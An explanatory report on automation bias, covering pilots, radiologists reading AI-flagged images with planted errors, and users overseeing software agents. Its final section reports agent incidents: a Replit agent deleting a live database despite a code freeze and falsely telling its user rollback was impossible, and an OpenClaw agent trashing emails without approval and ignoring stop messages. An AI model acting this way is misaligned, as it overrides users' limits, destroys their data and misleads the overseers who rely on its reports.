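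Twelve pilots tried COMBI in a simulator at Thales in Bordeaux. The reported saving of at least ten minutes is large, and the crew can use that time to check the suggestion. But a crew that accepts the first airport within seconds also saves ten minutes, and may not notice that the database has the wrong runway length. We would learn more about safety from the trial if some suggestions contained such a mistake and the experimenters counted how many crews found it.

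A third prototype, for airport control towers, proposes a new order for take-offs and landings, and the change goes ahead if the controller does nothing for a short time. This saves work when the tower is busy. But the software does not distinguish a controller who has considered the change from one who is looking elsewhere, so the record of accepted changes is not evidence of human oversight.

The pilots and controllers did not overtrust the prototypes, but they knew these were prototypes. They would probably be less wary of a certified product that had been right for two years. Many warned that a single serious mistake would make them stop using such a tool. If they are right, some pilots could go from relying on it heavily to ignoring it, and their trust would be miscalibrated in both cases.

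The trials were also small. Like the pump test with 15 nurses, a trial with 12 pilots can reveal faults in a design but cannot show that failures are rare. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of pilots fail, experimenters would need 59 different pilots to succeed in a row.

### Requirements without a pass mark

An engineer could object that much of this is too vague to count as a safety requirement, which someone should be able to check. The question "Can the pilot stay ahead of events, except for short periods?" doesn't specify how short the periods must be or how many pilots must manage it. The designers of FOCUS, who were judging their own assistant, answered yes for a pilot who could at first only react. Another team could have answered no based on the same trial.

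Kirwan answers that a team must support each yes with a reason and evidence, and that the set of requirements has to work at every stage of development. A team with only an early concept can leave a question open and return to it once it has a prototype and pilots to test it with. Human factors specialists already make a similar argument for changes to European air traffic control, showing where a design follows the principles and where it does not. Kirwan admits that there is no straightforward measure for some matters, such as how easily a crew can make sense of a confusing emergency. For these, the best available evidence comes from a realistic simulation, with measurements of situation awareness and aircraft safety and a discussion with the pilots afterwards.

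That is a good defence of the questions as a design tool, and the 27 points for FOCUS support it. It is less convincing for approval, where a regulator has to decide yes or no. A team seeking approval could turn the workload question into a requirement such as "After a lightning strike, at least 95% of pilots shall return the aircraft to stable flight within 30 seconds." These figures are invented. The team would have to choose and defend its own, and an independent assessor could then test whether the aircraft meets the requirement.

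Complacency is harder to turn into a requirement. Kirwan asks how to certify a system whose AI can fail and whose users are likely to become complacent, and suggests running simulations for months to let experimenters watch habits form. These would be expensive, but they would cover the long uneventful periods that short tests, including those of nurses and drivers, leave out.

Precise figures would not have been enough to make the MAX safe either. Four seconds for a pilot to respond is a clear pass mark, and Boeing had a simulator in which to test it, but the tests left out the other alerts in the cockpit. Whether those alerts might interfere with the pilots' response is a question with no pass mark, but asking it might have led someone to switch on the stick shaker during the tests.

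## AI advice in reading medical images

A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI usually gets no immediate sign of the error, whereas the pilots of the 737 MAX knew within seconds that something was wrong, even if they could not tell what it was. A tumour that both the software and the radiologist missed may be found only a year or two later, when the patient has symptoms.

Radiologists, whom researchers call readers, interpret X-rays and scans. AI software may mark suspicious areas, give a score or suggest a diagnosis, but the reader makes the decision and rarely has to make it within seconds. The reader's job is to accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure how well readers do this because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually establishes what the image showed.

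### Planting errors on purpose

Hospital records are a poor basis for measuring how often wrong AI advice misleads radiologists. A good AI is seldom wrong, nobody knows at the time when it is wrong, and a radiologist who agrees with it may have reached the same view alone. Experimenters therefore collect images whose correct reading is already known and attach AI advice to each one, deliberately making some of the advice wrong. Ideally, they also have radiologists read the same images without advice.

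Testing readers without AI lets experimenters measure the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice separately. Suppose readers get 70% of a set of images right alone, 80% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Correct advice then raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 20. An experimenter who compared only the 80% with the 50% and treated the whole 30-point gap as harm would overstate the harm by half.

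Researchers studied computer-aided detection in a similar way long before today's AI. This older software marked suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. Its wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had correctly identified without it, according to the short history in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

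In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category in BI-RADS, a standard system that runs from clearly benign to probably malignant and guides what doctors do next. The screen showed a suggested category and a heatmap, a coloured overlay that highlights parts of the image. The radiologists believed an AI was helping them, but the suggestions came from the researchers.

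The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Experience | Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced readers had more than 15 years' experience on average. They still got more than half of the cases the AI had labelled wrongly wrong themselves. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, which in practice would mean unnecessary tests for healthy women. But when the AI suggested the correct category, all three groups still chose a different one in about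 one case in five.

The experiment had no unaided readings, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later critical review, calls the experiment the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated. That system also gave the wrong category in 30% of cases, which would make it a poor product. If it had been wrong in only 5% of cases and the inexperienced readers had responded to its advice in the same way, they would have been right in 77% of cases overall (0.95 × 79.7 + 0.05 × 19.8). However, they might have trusted a more accurate AI more and followed its errors more often.

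### Cancers that a real AI had missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing comparison between reading with and without AI. Ten readers from the British NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and scored them. The study used the AI's real errors instead of invented ones, deliberately including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women it had flagged.

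On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they worked with the AI. Anyone writing a safety case in which the reader serves as a check on the AI needs the miss rate with the AI, which is 61%, rather than the 29% for readers working alone.

Wrong flags had the opposite effect. Of the healthy women the AI flagged, readers correctly cleared 21% when reading alone and 39% when using the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that the AI marked with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. A low score may have reassured some readers about a spot that had worried them.

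Eye-tracking partly explains the missed cancers. Readers fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it, much as the Swedish test drivers watched an obstacle and expected the car to deal with it.

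The researchers advise manufacturers to focus on reducing misses, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They warn against simply adding more marks. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. The study is small, and every reader read the cases without AI first, so remembering them could have affected the second round.

False alarms do mislead people elsewhere. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly flagged it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that expertise protects against false alarms, especially given how Dratsch's experts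 did.

It is also uncertain how much of the effect is due to automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy under either label. If that holds generally, wrong advice from a colleague can do similar damage, so a fair judgement of AI has to compare its wrong advice with a colleague's.

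### Doctors using a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran with 44 doctors in 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model, or ignore them and use conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

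Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice on three of its six cases averaged 73.3%. If the second group also scored 84.9% on the three cases with sound advice, it must have scored about 62% on the other three (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). The doctors therefore didn't adopt all the errors. This trial also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without the advice.

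### Two measures of reliance

Accuracy alone does not show how a reader uses advice. Someone who always agrees with a good AI will be accurate but will never catch its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Experimenters measure both by asking the reader for an answer before and after the advice and looking only at the cases where the advice could have changed the result.

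*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes such a method, developed by Schemmer and colleagues. Here it is with invented numbers for a radiologist who reads 100 scans:

| First answer | AI's advice | Scans | Keeps the first answer | Changes to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Right | Right | 66 | 66 | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 4 | – |

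The two measures are:

follows wrong advice = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

rejects right advice = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

The radiologist alone gets 76 scans right (10 + 66), and the AI alone gets 86 right (20 + 66). Together they get 87 right (6 + 15 + 66), which is 11 more than the radiologist alone but only one more than the AI alone.

Suppose the hospital now puts up a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and the radiologist becomes more reluctant to change an answer. The radiologist follows wrong advice on only 2 of the 10 scans (20%, down from 40%) but rejects right advice on 11 of the 20 (55%, up from 25%). The radiologist and the AI together now get 83 scans right instead of 87.

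This happens because the radiologist can see that the AI disagrees but does not know which row of the table the scan belongs to. A general warning makes the radiologist resist the AI in every disagreement, including those where it is right. To lower both rates at once, the radiologist needs a way to tell good advice from bad, which Lee and See would call better resolution.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment with 400 people that used logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimates of how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered, saw advice from a language model that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. The researchers tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and hints that left out the final answer. These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the model altogether. Only the disclaimer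 improved the balance between over-reliance and under-reliance, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

Published rates are easy to misread when the denominators differ. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reported an automation bias rate of about 7% among medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgements out of 560 assessments, a total that includes assessments where the advice was right. The experts changed their minds to agree with right advice only 29 times, so most of their changes made their judgements worse. Time pressure did not increase the number of overturned judgements, but it made the resulting errors larger.

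### Both errors in hospitals

Radiologists in a Stockholm hospital seem to have leaned towards rejecting the AI's advice. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI served as a third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. According to DOTmed, radiologists called back 4.6% of women for further tests when only the AI had flagged the mammogram, and 14.2% when only one radiologist had, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers thought radiologists agreed too often with wrong flags and too seldom with right ones. Making radiologists more sceptical in general would help them reject wrong flags but also lead them to reject more right ones.

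Radiologists' reliance on AI can also change with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as an American hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all. The drop in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned how good the software was, or that they had stopped checking. Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations, but a hospital could by having independent experts review a random sample of the accepted flags.

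### Showing confidence

One remedy, which Dratsch suggested in 2023, is to show how confident the AI is in each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

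The traffic light showed the average rating from three different language models, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a measure of the first model's confidence. That probably explains much of its value, but the light could still be green for an error that all the models share. The overall score combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so the benefit could come from doctors catching errors, trusting good advice more, or both.

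Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a model's output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. It would mean that only if about 87 of every 100 patients with that score had cancer, which a hospital would have to check on its own patients.

### Showing explanations

Explanations of AI advice have produced contradictory results. In an experiment led by Pesapane, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds: alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed 36.1% of the altered suggestions without heatmaps and 17.8% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The heatmap round came last, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the same mammograms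 for a third time.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, by contrast, participants reading X-rays became less accurate when they saw a heatmap and improved again when the AI gave a diagnosis and a percentage confidence. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

The effect of written explanations varies as much. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients, each from a short description and one or two scans. The errors in the advice were GPT-4's own. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

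| Advice from the AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Did not follow a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 30% | 6–9% |

The list of five diagnoses was worst on both measures. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best accuracy, 12.2 percentage points above radiologists working alone. The researchers believe it helped doctors spot the AI's mistakes.

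Step-by-step reasoning plausibly helped radiologists reject wrong advice more often than the list did. Compared with a bare diagnosis, however, it mainly led them to accept right advice more often, and they followed wrong advice about as often. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The radiologists' advantage from seeing the reasoning was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, though it remained in another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists. For a safety case, the reasoning made the doctor and AI together more accurate, but it did not clearly make the doctor better at catching the AI's errors.

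### Asking for the reader's own judgement first

Radiologists who record their own reading before opening the AI's cannot begin with its answer in mind. Pesapane recommends this practice to trainees, but it made little difference in Pesapane's own experiment. Readers who saw the AI's answer first followed 65 of 180 altered suggestions, and readers who gave their own answer first switched from a correct reading to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180.

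Writing down a first answer may also make the advice less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which advice improved diagnoses when doctors received it before forming a first idea, but helped very little afterwards. A reader who has committed to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad. The written first answer is still useful because it fills in the "before" column of the reliance table for every scan, so the hospital can measure both errors in routine work.

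### Training and known errors

The 44 doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have reduced the effect without eliminating it. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable and recommends teaching them the limits of AI early.

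Unlike general instruction, practice with known errors has trainees read real cases, accept or reject the AI's advice, and then learn the correct answer. Dratsch's opening round instead gave readers ten correct suggestions in a row, which taught them to trust the system. Researchers could test the remedy by repeating that experiment with two groups. One would start with the same ten correct suggestions, and the other with seven correct and three wrong, followed by feedback. If the second group then followed fewer wrong suggestions without rejecting more right ones, the practice would have taught them to tell right advice from wrong, not just to be more suspicious. The practice errors should resemble the AI's real ones, because a reader trained on random mistakes may not learn which tumours the software tends to miss.

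### Giving advice on only some cases

Software could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made diagnoses alone, with all of an AI's predictions, or with some of them withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed a condition. They may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

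The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with some right ones. Software in clinical use doesn't have the true diagnoses to check against, so a hospital should expect a smaller benefit. When a prediction is withheld, the screen should at least say so, so that nobody mistakes a blank for an all-clear.

### A hundred thousand women in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to screening with or without AI, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the AI group, the AI scored every mammogram, and the score determined how much human attention each one received.

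In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Conti, Capetti and colleagues add in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that the radiologists looked at the image first without the AI's marks and then with them.

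According to ecancer, early results showed that the AI group had 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, without more false alarms. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not necessarily good. In the first analysis, the AI group had 60 cancers that had not yet spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, compared with 38 in the standard group. Some of these may never have needed treatment.

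*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which address that doubt by counting interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between screenings or within two years of the last one, after screening had not found them. The AI group had 12% fewer. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones. Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group than the 73.8% of standard screening. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

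The researchers designed the trial to test whether screening with AI support was no worse than standard screening, and the results support that conclusion well. The 12% reduction is encouraging but less certain.

Two larger programmes also detected more cancers with AI, though neither assigned women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. After Denmark's programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

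### Why both results can be true

The seeded-error experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measures the result over all women, and the AI is right about most of them. MASAI's count of interval cancers includes those that the AI missed in women whose radiologists trusted it. The trial therefore shows that any harm from automation bias did not outweigh the benefits of using the AI, but it does not show that the bias was absent.

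An invented programme shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 of the women screened have cancer, and the AI misses 100 of them. If the readers behave like Taib's, they find 71 of those 100 when working alone and 39 when working with the AI, a loss of 32. Now suppose that its marks raise their detection rate on the other 900 from 75% to 85%, a gain of 90. The total rises from 746 to 804 cancers found. With these rates, AI support would be harmful only if the AI missed more than about 24% of cancers, because

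0.32 × *m* = 0.10 × (1 − *m*) when *m* ≈ 0.24

where *m* is the share it misses. The 32 women are still worse off than they would have been without AI, so there is good reason to reduce automation bias even in a programme that works.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the same pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. Among 5,264 readings with AI, 477 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, or 2.3%. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of these, but in 81 of those 93 they had already been wrong without the AI.

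That leaves 12 readings in which a pathologist abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's error. At most 39 of the 120 could have started with a correct diagnosis (120 − 81), so pathologists abandoned at least 31% of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted (12 ÷ 39). This is close to the 34% in Pesapane's mammography experiment, though that figure counts all the altered cases. The pathologists seldom received wrong advice, but they were not especially resistant to it.

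MASAI's procedure also helped, because two radiologists still read the riskiest mammograms and readers saw each image before the AI's marks. The standard group had its own bias, because the second radiologist could see the first one's decision. If Gaube and colleagues are right that wrong advice does similar harm whether it comes from a person or an AI, MASAI compared two kinds of fallible advice.

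These results apply to the software, threshold and procedure that the trial tested. A hospital would need new evidence if it had only one radiologist read even the highest-risk mammograms, or if it showed the marks from the start. It would also need new evidence if its radiologists had used the system for years, because reliance can grow, as it did with the blood-clot software.

### Does using AI erode skill?

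All these comparisons take the reader's unaided ability as fixed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied whether that ability declines after exposure to AI in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the live video.

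The researchers studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. Among 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those examined in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% of those examined in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and AI exposure remained associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

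The main objection is that a comparison of two periods cannot isolate the effect of AI. The patients, the staff or the number of examinations per day may also have changed, and adjusting for age and sex removes only some of these differences. There is also contrary evidence. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal that doctors who use such software learn from it over time.

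Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill, since three months is a short time in which to forget what an adenoma looks like. Doctors who had grown used to marks on the screen may instead have searched less thoroughly on days without them. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that the result suggests a negative effect on doctors' behaviour. The distinction matters because a reminder might quickly restore the habit of searching thoroughly, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

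A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and regularly test both groups on patients examined without it. If detection fell in the AI group and recovered within a few unaided days, the cause would probably be attention. Each group would need about 820 test patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, and in practice more, because results from patients of the same doctor are not independent. Hospitals could track unaided detection without waiting for the trial by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days, which would also give their doctors regular practice.

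## Software agents: approving, interrupting and undoing their actions

A software agent is an AI model with tools that let it edit files, run commands, send messages or change a database on a user's behalf. It can act by itself, whereas software that reads mammograms only gives advice, and nothing happens to the patient until a doctor acts on it. The user of an agent has to decide what it may do, stop it when it goes wrong, and undo what it should not have done.

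### From the task to the undo button

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow page on a shop's website. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The developer describes the task.
2. The developer or the employer sets the agent's permissions, such as access to the website's code but not to the customer database.
3. The agent proposes an action, such as a command that deletes old temporary files.
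4. If the action needs approval, a prompt shows the command, and the developer approves or rejects it.
5. The computer runs the command and returns the result to the agent, which proposes the next action. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times.
6. A log records each action.
7. If something has gone wrong, the developer uses the log to find it and restores an earlier version.

Users can easily mistake an instruction for a permission setting. An instruction such as "Do not touch the customer database" influences which action the model chooses, but the model may still choose wrongly. If the agent's account has no access to the database, any command to read or change it will fail.

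### Which actions can be undone

A wrong approval does little harm if the user can quickly reverse the action. Designers should therefore consider how hard each action is to undo when deciding which ones need approval.

| What undoing takes | Examples | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading a file, searching an inbox | Never, though secret files may have to be off limits |
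| One step, at any time | Editing a file whose earlier versions are saved | Never; the user reviews the finished work |
| A backup, or action before a deadline | Deleting records that a backup contains, moving emails to the trash | Once per large batch, after checking that restoration works |
| Other people's help, or more than anyone can do | Sending a message, making a payment, deleting the only backup | Every time, with a preview |

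Few actions belong in the last row. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own Claude models to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would take four irreversible ones. If the user spends 20 seconds reading each prompt carefully, approving all 500 actions would take about 2 hours 47 minutes, while approving only the irreversible ones would take 80 seconds.

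The four are hard to recognise. Claude judged each action mostly from the request around it, and could not inspect the customer's backups. The same verb can also belong in different rows. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

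Messages are even harder to undo, because recipients may read them before anyone reacts. In early 2026 the engineer Chris Boyd gave the agent OpenClaw access to his text messages. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

### A database deleted during a code freeze

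In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. By SaaStr's own count, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. It still ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. SaaStr had assumed that the test version of the app used a separate database, but at the time Replit provided one database for both testing and live use, so commands that would have been harmless in a test database destroyed real data.

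Nobody had a chance to stop the deletion, because Lemkin learned of it only after it was complete. He also could not have enforced the freeze beforehand because, according to SaaStr, Replit had no way to do so.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns the project to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one, and "the rollback did work", he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. However, a Replit rollback reverses every change made after the chosen point, including the user's own edits, according to Replit's description in The Stack.

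SaaStr attributes the false answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin nearly gave up on data that he could restore. When a user needs to know whether an agent's mistake is reversible, the answer should come from the backup system itself, because the agent is the component that has just failed.

Within days, Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, restricted the agent to the test database by default, improved restoration and gave the agent the missing documentation. It also announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. The separation is the strongest of these changes because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction. SaaStr points out that the planning mode does not enforce a freeze on an agent that is working. To enforce one, Replit would have to withdraw the agent's permission to change anything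 until the user restores it.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions from her phone. She asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

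The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. OpenClaw then condensed the earlier text, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction to wait. She believed the agent was only making suggestions when it had begun to act, which is a case of mode confusion.

The weeks of testing could not have revealed this fault, because the small inbox never triggered compaction. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Leveson's rule that operator error is a product of the work environment applies here too, because OpenClaw had accepted a safety limit where it could disappear without notice.

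Yue sent several messages ordering the agent to stop, but none worked, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. Readers later told her that OpenClaw treats the word "stop" on its own as a built-in command. If so, the product had a working stop command, but a specialist did not find it while her emails were disappearing. Users in a hurry should be able to stop an agent without having to guess the right word.

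Accounts differ on what was lost. Wang and colleagues write that the agent "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of a command to "trash" everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Gmail keeps trashed emails for 30 days unless the user empties the trash first, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*. If the agent did nothing beyond that command, Yue could have recovered the emails.

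Afterwards the agent wrote the approval rule into its permanent memory, which compaction does not erase. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the agent's statement that it would "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". But the rule is still text that the model may fail to follow. Read-only access to the inbox would have been enough for this task, which needed only suggestions.

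### Approving 97 prompts in 100

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users for approval before running commands or modifying files. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them.

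A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve commands without reading them, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were safe. To find out whether people were reading, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

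The table below shows what those rates could mean for a developer who sees 1,000 prompts, assuming 10 are dangerous. In each row, the developer approves 970 prompts and rejects 30.

| How the developer reviews | Safe commands rejected | Dangerous commands rejected | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and understands every prompt | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the testers | 28.6 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
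| Rejects prompts at random | 29.7 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

All three developers approve 97% of prompts, so the approval rate doesn't show whether the prompts protect anybody. To find out, a company has to plant prompts for dangerous actions and count how many the developers approve. In this example, 99 prompts in 100 are also false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley would expect people to start ignoring the prompts.

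The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with none of their own data at risk, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was comparing them with a product it wanted to promote. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within sessions is consistent with fatigue, and even a true rate several times higher would be too low for a safety case.

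People pay more attention to some other approval requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the rate doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, but it does show that they don't approve everything by reflex. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it describes the whole job, whereas a prompt interrupts the work for approval of one line.

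Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users let agents run without approvals more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt them more often. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Over the same span, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

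Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step beforehand, as beginners do, to watching and stepping in, as experienced users do. It concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises regulators not to require approval of every action. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment supports the point about routine prompts.

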